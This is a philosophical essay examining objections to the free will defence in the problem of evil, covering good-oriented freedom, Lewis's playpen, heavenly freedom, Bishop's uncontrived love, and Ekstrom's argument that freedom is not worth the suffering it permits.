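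Good-oriented freedom does not guarantee generosity. Ana might be able to return the wallet with or without also spending her afternoon helping the owner cancel his cards. Cohen allows that possibly every person would always choose a merely acceptable act over a better one. This would be a counterpart of transworld depravity among people who never do wrong.

Cowan and his colleague Greg Welty say that people like this can be the ultimate source of what they do and can always do otherwise. This is true of Ana's choice to post the wallet rather than deliver it, but not of her returning it rather than keeping it, because God gave her the nature that rules out theft. On Kane's condition, she is responsible for how she returns the wallet but not for being honest about it. God has settled her honesty much as he does in role D. If duty ever allowed her only one option, she would have no free choice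 about taking it.

Quentin Smith argued that creatures could have the freedom God has, since God cannot do wrong yet surely has every valuable kind of freedom. *The Essential Divine Perfection Objection to the Free Will Defense* replies that the comparison fails because creatures, unlike God, are created. Pruss's 2002 defence supports this with the reply a libertarian can make to Wolf, that Ana got her goodness from someone else and God did not. This reply shows that Ana would not have God's kind of freedom, but hers might still be worth having.

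### Suspending freedom

God could instead leave Ana free to do wrong and take that freedom away whenever she was about to misuse it. If she would otherwise keep the evening wallet, he determines her to return it, and then makes her free again. Plantinga says God cannot give people the freedom to do evil and at the same time prevent them from doing it. This plan is consistent with that, because on each occasion Ana is either free or prevented. Unlike Bishop's strategy, it does not involve the claim that the acts God causes are as good as free.

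The plan would prevent every wrong act, but how much freedom it would leave Ana depends on what she would freely do. If she would do right nineteen times out of twenty, she keeps nineteen free choices. If she has transworld depravity in Otte's repaired sense, she keeps none. She would do wrong at her first free choice, so God suspends her freedom there. Her next opportunity would then be her first free choice, and she would do wrong there too, and so on for the rest of her life. A critic who recommends this plan therefore has to deny that everyone might have transworld depravity.

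As in Bishop's strategy, God would need middle knowledge to step in only when necessary. Without it, he would have to suspend Ana's freedom whenever the risk seemed too high, and would thereby take away many choices she would have made well.

### Letting the choice stand and blocking the harm

Steven Boër argued in 1978 that God could let people choose as wickedly as they liked and use miracles to keep their choices from hurting anyone. Lewis gives the example of Stalin, whom God could have put in a "playpen" where the evil he freely did would harm nobody. Stalin would not have had to know, and he would have been just as free, in Plantinga's sense, to do evil.

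God could wait until Stalin had given an order and then make sure that it came to nothing. He would not have to interfere with anyone's will or know beforehand what anyone would do, so the plan is open to a God without middle knowledge, and it would work even if everyone had transworld depravity. All the malice and all the guilty decisions would remain. Lewis adds that God could have gone further, controlling everyone's behaviour and leaving only their thoughts free. If wicked thoughts are wrong, people could still do wrong, for example by spending an hour silently composing a tirade against God.

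It would be hard to keep the playpen secret. If every poisoning failed, people would stop believing that cyanide kills, and by Swinburne's argument they could then no longer decide to poison anyone with it. To preserve such choices, God would have to make the failures look like successes, so that Stalin saw illusory prisoners suffer. Without this deception, people could still hate one another, but they would eventually run out of ways to try to do harm and be free in little more than their thoughts.

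### Weaker hands

God could also have made people who were unable to hurt each other much. Their bodies might heal within minutes, or they might need so little that theft hardly mattered. The expected harm from wrongdoing is the number of temptations, times the chance of giving in to each, times the average harm that results. Making Ana likely to resist temptation reduces only the second factor, but God could also reduce the third by limiting how much harm she is able to do. If the worst she could do was spoil somebody's afternoon, a 99.9% reliable Ana facing ten thousand temptations would be expected to spoil at most about ten afternoons.

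This requires neither deception nor constant miracles. People would learn from experience what they could do to each other, and could still choose to do it. But they would make as many wrong choices as before, and these would still cause some suffering. To prevent all of it, God would have to completely remove their power to hurt each other. People who knew they could not hurt anyone would have as little opportunity to try as people who had discovered the playpen.

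### No wrongdoing and no suffering

Critics of the free will defence often conflate the claim that God could have had free people who never did wrong with the claim that he could have had free people who never suffered. Neither claim implies the other. Cowan's people could still die of malaria, lose their children in an earthquake, or skid on an icy road and kill a cyclist. Lewis's playpen could be full of would-be murderers who never caused anyone pain.

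If libertarianism is true, a critic has two main ways to argue that God could have had free people who never did wrong. She can argue that God could have brought about a world in which people could do wrong but never do, which would be impossible if universal transworld depravity were true. Pruss's example of Eve is an argument of this kind. Or she can argue, with Cowan, that people who can choose only among goods are free enough.

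She needs neither argument to show that God could have had free people who never suffered. She needs only to claim that God could have controlled the results of people's choices and the effects of nature on their bodies without making them unfree. Transworld depravity does not answer this claim, because it concerns what people would choose, not the results of their choices. Lewis concludes that without a solution to the playpen problem, an appeal to free will does not explain "the sort of evil that actually takes place".

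Plantinga's defence relies on something like the claim that all suffering comes from wrongdoing, so that a world without wrongdoing would have no suffering. According to the critic Raymond Bradley, it attributes moral evil to human beings and natural evil, such as diseases and earthquakes, to Satan, who is also a free creature choosing wrongly. Boyce (2011), in *Non-Moral Evil and the Free Will Defense*, objects that this does not show that God could coexist with evils for which no creature is responsible, and many people firmly believe that there are such evils. If they are right that nobody causes malaria, the defence does not explain why God permits it, even if everyone has transworld depravity.

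God could also have combined the kind of freedom Cowan describes with a natural world that never hurt anybody. People would choose freely among good things, and nobody would do wrong or suffer. Libertarians who grant that such a world is possible cannot say that the choices of free creatures might have prevented God from creating it. To defend God for not creating it, they have to say that it would lack some good that our world contains.

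## Is there a good that only uncontrolled freedom makes possible?

The people in that harmless world already make free choices, so the missing good cannot be free choice itself. It would have to depend on their ability to do wrong, or on nobody else having settled what they are like or what they do.

### The freedom to do wrong

Plantinga calls an action morally significant for a person if it would be wrong for her to do it and right not to, or the other way round. A person is significantly free if she is free to do or not do such an action. Ana is significantly free when she can either return the wallet or keep it, but not when she can only choose between posting it and taking it to the owner's door. If moral good depends on this kind of freedom, as Plantinga holds, people with good-oriented freedom could do nothing morally good.

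In *Incompatibilism, Sin, and Free Will in Heaven*, Pawl and Timpe (2009) argue that Plantinga's definition of a significantly free choice is too narrow. It excludes a choice between giving money to Oxfam and giving it to a local homeless shelter, as well as every choice to do more than duty requires. They also imagine a Satan who has made himself too vicious to do anything good. He wants to punish a virtuous woman named Teresa and must choose between covering her children in boils, sending demons to tear her apart and torturing her to death himself. The definition excludes his choice too, though each option carries moral weight.

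Pawl and Timpe define morally relevant freedom as the freedom to choose between at least two options, one of which is better than the other. Ana has it if, after returning a wallet, she can either go home or spend the afternoon helping the owner cancel his cards. Cowan uses this definition to argue against Plantinga that people who could never do wrong could still do good, and could do more or less of it. He knows of no argument from Plantinga that this freedom would not be enough.

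Plantinga's defenders could reply that such people would deserve credit for their generosity but not for their honesty. If there is something especially admirable about being able to do wrong and not doing it, the world she describes lacks it.

### Refraining from evil

A. A. Howsepian argued in 2008 that something good is lost without libertarian freedom. He accepts that this freedom has no value in itself, since neither God nor the saints in heaven can do evil, but he thinks it is valuable because it helps people become good. According to Cowan's account of the argument, Howsepian counts refraining from evil as a good distinct from doing good actions. To refrain from something is to intend not to do it. Howsepian thinks a rational person cannot intend to do what she knows is impossible for her, and so cannot refrain from it either. On this view, if two people perform the same good actions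 and neither ever does wrong, the one with libertarian freedom has done more good, because she has also refrained from evil.

Cowan replies that a determined person cannot avoid her good actions, just as she cannot perform the evil ones. Howsepian allows that she is responsible for the good actions, so he has no reason to deny that she is responsible for not doing the evil ones. Cowan proposes that someone refrains from an evil act if she understands that it is evil and chooses not to do it because she does not want to do evil. He also objects to Howsepian's method of counting good deeds, which ranks a person who resists strong desires to do evil above one whose character leaves her unable to do it. The method also implies that Jesus, who most Christians believe could not sin, was less good in this respect than ordinary people who resist temptation.

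Another weakness of Howsepian's argument is that it depends on what the person knows. Someone who believes that God has settled all her choices knows that one of her options is impossible, but not which one until she has decided. Ana in role D can therefore intend not to keep the wallet. Howsepian's condition excludes only people who know beforehand that they could never steal. His target was compatibilism, but the argument works better against Cowan's proposal, in which people always find evil repugnant and might come to know this about themselves. Even then, God could have preserved their ability to refrain without any actual wrongdoing, by leaving them unsure of their own goodness.

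### Being good in heaven

Christians have traditionally believed that the redeemed in heaven are free but unable to sin. If so, God seems not to need wrongdoing on earth in order to have free people. The critic Michael Martin asked why God did not make a world that was heavenly from beginning to end.

Some philosophers give up part of the traditional belief. John Donnelly holds that the redeemed can still sin and may be evicted from heaven if they do. Pawl and Timpe answer with an argument from Augustine. If two people are otherwise equally happy but only one is certain that her happiness will last, she is happier, so someone who might be evicted does not have the greatest happiness. A Molinist could say instead that God plays role C for eternity, placing the redeemed only where they would freely do right. Pawl and Timpe object that the redeemed would then fall short of perfection, since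 they would behave well only because God kept them out of situations in which they would sin.

For their own answer, Pawl and Timpe develop a proposal by James Sennett that relies on derivative freedom. The characters of the redeemed prevent them from sinning, but they formed those characters through free choices on earth. Character affects both what a person sees as a reason and how much weight she gives it. Pawl and Timpe say they could not torture a child for a nickel, because they see no good reason to, and that this does not make them unfree. The redeemed are in the same position with every sin. Unlike Sennett, Pawl and Timpe think the redeemed also make undetermined choices, such as whether to sing in the heavenly choir or play the harp, or whether to pray for all their descendants or for one friend.

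If Pawl and Timpe are right, God could not have started the world with heaven. Suppose he had created exact duplicates of the redeemed, with perfect characters from their first moment. The duplicates' goodness would have come from God rather than from their own choices, so Pawl and Timpe deny that they would be free. The good that requires a risk of wrongdoing would then be a character formed by one's own choices.

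But Pawl and Timpe overstate the difference between the redeemed and their duplicates. On their own view, a perfect character leaves some choices open, so a duplicate could choose between singing in the choir and playing the harp as freely as her original does. The duplicates would have what Cowan calls good-oriented freedom, and would lack only responsibility for being good in the first place.

Even the redeemed may not have much of this responsibility. Yujin Nagasawa, Graham Oppy and Nick Trakakis find it implausible that anyone dies with a character that makes every evil choice impossible, or with one formed solely by free choices. Pawl and Timpe suggest that people could finish forming their characters in purgatory. They also allow that much of this formation comes from God's grace, and require only that a person's free cooperation play some part. If a small part is enough, it is hard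 to see why God needed to expose people to so much evil to obtain it. Matheson (2017) argues in *Tracing and heavenly freedom* that their account is untenable and sketches an alternative on which the redeemed are able to sin.

### God's own goodness

God cannot do evil and never could, yet theists call him free and praise his goodness. Cowan (2011), in *Compatibilism and the Sinlessness of the Redeemed in Heaven*, asks why human beings should need a period of riskier freedom if God does not. He would find it mystifying to deny that Adam and Eve were responsible for their choices if God had made them unable to sin from the beginning. On his simpler compatibilist account of heaven, the redeemed freely choose the good because they want only what is good, and it does not matter how they came to be that way.

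Pawl and Timpe (2013), in *Heavenly Freedom*, give four reasons for treating God differently from human beings. God has his moral character essentially, so he could not have had another. He does not change. He exists outside time, which makes it doubtful that he has a history. If he is perfectly simple, he is identical with his character. Human beings differ from God in all these respects, so Pawl and Timpe expect human freedom to differ too.

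These are good reasons to think that God could not have acquired his goodness through free choices. They do not show that human beings must acquire theirs that way, since something that can develop gradually might also exist complete from the start. A better reason to treat the two cases differently is the libertarian's reply to Wolf, that nobody gave God his goodness. Cowan notes that the eleventh-century theologian Anselm argued this way, and answers that God did not choose his character either. A libertarian will say it matters whether a character came from an outside source, not whether it was chosen. But then she has to explain why someone who was given their character should be worth less than someone who has the same character without having been given it.

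Pawl and Timpe also deny that freedom with the ability to sin is better in itself than freedom without it, since God is free but cannot sin. If they are right, Plantinga's significant freedom is at most a means to something else, such as a character of one's own making. In *God, Heavenly Freedom, and Evil*, Cowan maintained that their reply had undermined neither his compatibilist explanation of heaven nor his criticisms of theirs.

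If God could have determined everyone to do right freely, as Cowan's explanation implies, the free will defence is false as an account of why God permits evil. Cowan would replace it with the claim that some goods, such as courage and mercy, require moral evil, so even a God who determines everything cannot bring them about without it. This claim does not rely on uncontrolled freedom, and it faces Bishop's objection to Martin Davies that many wrongs do not bring out any such virtue.

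Cowan's other criticism is that morally relevant freedom may not exist in heaven. Pawl and Timpe had argued that people who are already perfect can still become better by doing more than duty requires. They said such people can come to hold on to virtue more firmly, as someone twenty years sober holds on to sobriety more firmly than someone who has just stopped drinking, and so come ever closer to God. Cowan objects that nobody in heaven would pass up a chance to come closer to God, so the redeemed could choose freely only between equally good options, where it does not matter which they choose.

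Pawl and Timpe replied that they were willing to give up the idea that the redeemed come closer to God, and that the redeemed would be free even without morally relevant choices. But a perfectly generous person would seem to have enough reason to do the better thing. This is less of a problem for people with good-oriented freedom, who can hate evil without always preferring what is best. So a free choice between better and worse may require some imperfection in the person choosing, but it does not require the ability to do wrong.

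### Love that nobody has contrived

Bishop finds free* acts almost as good as free ones. He proposes that a free will defender should treat freedom as a necessary condition of a higher good, the best kind of mutual love. If God made sure that everyone always did right, he would be arranging how people loved one another. Bishop thinks that love arranged in this way would not have the highest value, even if the lovers were free. Compatibilists can therefore accept the proposal too.

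Bishop first considers love between God and human beings. If God ensures that a person will love him, he takes no risk that she won't, and the relationship is less mutual. But Bishop doubts that greater mutuality could justify permitting moral evil, partly because a relationship between a creature and her creator perhaps can't be fully mutual anyway. He therefore relies mainly on love between human beings.

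One objection is that nobody in a world of contrived love could tell that it was contrived. If God settled every choice that led Ana and Ben to marry and stay together for thirty years, they would feel exactly as they would if he had left them alone. Bishop asks us to imagine a woman who discovers that a powerful agent manipulated all the free choices by which she and her partner formed and maintained their relationship. She would be justified in feeling betrayed and in thinking much less of the relationship. Bishop infers that the relationship was never as valuable as it seemed, and that this would be true even if she had never found out.

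The inference is not secure. The woman may feel betrayed because somebody deceived her, or because she suspects his motives. If Ana learned that God had brought her and Ben together out of love for them both, she might be grateful. Bishop considers the point that a marriage is no less valuable because a matchmaker worked hard to arrange it. He replies that a matchmaker contrives only some aspects of how a relationship begins, whereas God would contrive every aspect for as long as it lasted. The reply is fair, since Ana might mind much more if God had also decided every kind thing Ben ever said to her. But it suggests that people object to the extent of the control, so God might have had a good deal of influence over a marriage without spoiling it.

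In an argument by Joshua Rasmussen that Cowan discusses, Sally gives her husband Sam a love potion that causes him to buy her flowers. Rasmussen says the gift lacks a value it would have had if Sally had not made him give it. Cowan answers by reversing the roles. Sam loves daffodils, and instead of waiting to see whether Sally will buy him some, he treats her with such unselfish kindness that she feels compelled to do something for him and buys them. Cowan compares her to someone who cannot help admiring a beautiful work of art.

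The two stories differ in why the gift is given as well as in how far the outcome was settled. The potion causes Sam's gift without his seeing anything new to love in Sally, whereas Sally buys the daffodils because of what she sees in Sam. If God guaranteed Ana's love for Ben by letting her see clearly how lovable he was, her love would be more like Sally's gift than Sam's. The philosopher Laura Ekstrom makes a similar point about parents, whose love for their children is no less genuine if they cannot help it.

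Cowan also points out that people with good-oriented freedom are not made to perform any particular loving act. Ana could choose whether to marry Ben and how to show him affection, and God would have ensured only that she never wronged him. To deny that such love could have the highest value, Bishop needs a further claim, which he makes in answering proposals such as Boër's, on which God would keep people's choices from doing serious harm. He says that love can arguably have its highest value only if the lovers always have the power to seriously harm themselves and each other. This is doubtful. If a friend could never bring herself to betray us, we would not usually think less of the friendship. We might if we learned that somebody had made her that way, but then we would be objecting to how she came to be that way, not to her inability to harm us.

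Bishop worries that his proposal may count against God. He doubts that an all-knowing creator could leave a deterministic world to chance, so he thinks God could avoid contriving relationships only by creating an undetermined world and not making sure that people did right. Even then, Bishop is unsure that an all-powerful creator who keeps the world in existence from moment to moment could be distant enough from what people freely do. He suggests that perhaps God could make uncontrived love possible only by ceasing to be omnipotent.

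The seriousness of this worry depends on what God knows. A God with middle knowledge who lets Ana meet Ben already knows how their marriage will go, and has chosen a world that contains it. The God of open theism can hope they will love each other but cannot be certain. Bishop's proposal therefore suits open theists best, and theists who want God to have more control will find it harder to use.

### What victims bear

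Even if one of these goods requires uncontrolled freedom, it must also be worth the suffering that results. Ekstrom argues in *God, Suffering, and the Value of Free Will* (2021) that it is not. According to Byerly's *Review of God, Suffering, and the Value of Free Will*, she thinks a theist must defend the claims that human beings have libertarian freedom, that exercising it in certain valuable ways requires the evils of our world, and that the resulting goods outweigh those evils. Ekstrom considers love, moral responsibility, meaning and creativity, among other goods, and concludes that "the cost is simply too high".

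*Of Distributive Justice and Hellfire* (Rooney 2025) reports several of Ekstrom's arguments about whether free will is valuable in itself. If God told us that we were about to feel the greatest pain a human can feel so that we could have libertarian freedom, we would not be reassured. A harmful act is also worse when someone does it freely, which would be strange if freedom added value to whatever people did with it. And Ekstrom says that if someone were coming to hurt her children, the attacker's free will "would have absolutely zero value" in her decision about what to do.

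In a similar example from Cowan (2011), a father watches from his porch as his ten-year-old son picks up a large stone and kills a friend with it. The father could have reached the boy in time, but explains that free will is a great good that justifies the evil resulting from it. Nobody would accept this explanation. Pawl and Timpe agree that free will alone does not outweigh the evil in the world, and say they had always meant to count the other goods that require it as well.

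Both examples show that respect for someone's freedom is a poor reason to let a blow land, but not that free will has little value. A father who grabs the stone does not take away his son's freedom, because the boy has already decided to strike. Similarly, Ekstrom could stop the attacker without making his choice for him. The examples therefore support Lewis's conclusion that God could have let people choose and blocked the harm. They are a stronger objection to explaining suffering by free will than to explaining wrongdoing by it.

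Richard Swinburne thought that nobody would refuse to give their children libertarian freedom if they could. Ekstrom says that she would refuse, because of the harm they might do to themselves and others and the guilt they would incur. She thinks the kinds of freedom compatibilists describe might be valuable too, and they do not require the ability to do evil. So a child without libertarian freedom could still think, love and act on her own values, rather than being a puppet, and her goodness would not be at risk. People who believe that only libertarian freedom is real freedom will find Ekstrom's refusal much harder to accept than compatibilists will.

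She also considers the idea that suffering can bring people closer to God. She compares a God who used suffering this way to a parent who leaves the stairs without a safety gate so that a toddler will fall and run to the parent for comfort. Since sufferers may turn away from God instead, she thinks this theodicy also ultimately depends on the value of free will.

Ekstrom grants that God's existence is logically compatible with evil, but argues that the amount, intensity and unfair distribution of suffering are reasons to doubt that God exists. Her judgement about value, if correct, threatens the defence as well as the theodicies. The defence claims only that freedom is *possibly* worth the evil. But if freedom is not worth a certain amount of suffering, it is hard to see how it could have been worth the same suffering in some other possible world. The defence's claim might then be possible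 only in the sense that we cannot rule it out, as with Cain's example of gold.

Timpe, who reviewed the book, agrees that evil should lower a theist's confidence. He thinks the best reply is to combine several explanations, each covering some kinds of evil, and to weigh the remaining difficulty against the reasons for believing in God. Ekstrom doubts that any combination could account for the full range of evils.

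Rooney rejects the demand that free will outweigh evil. On his view, free will matters because it is part of being a person, and the dignity of persons makes it possible for them to deserve their characters and the consequences. He adds that union with God is immensely valuable, and that only a creature with an intellect and a will could have it. God can also turn past evils to the benefit of those who suffered them, so that they come to see what happened as worthwhile.

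But Rooney accepts that people can be united with God without ever sinning, as Catholics believe Mary was. Union with God therefore requires free will but not uncontrolled freedom. His account may show that a world containing evil can still be a good world for everyone in it, if God compensates every victim, but it does not identify anything that God could have obtained only by taking the risk. And although a murderer may deserve the consequences of his free choice, his victim has done nothing to deserve them.
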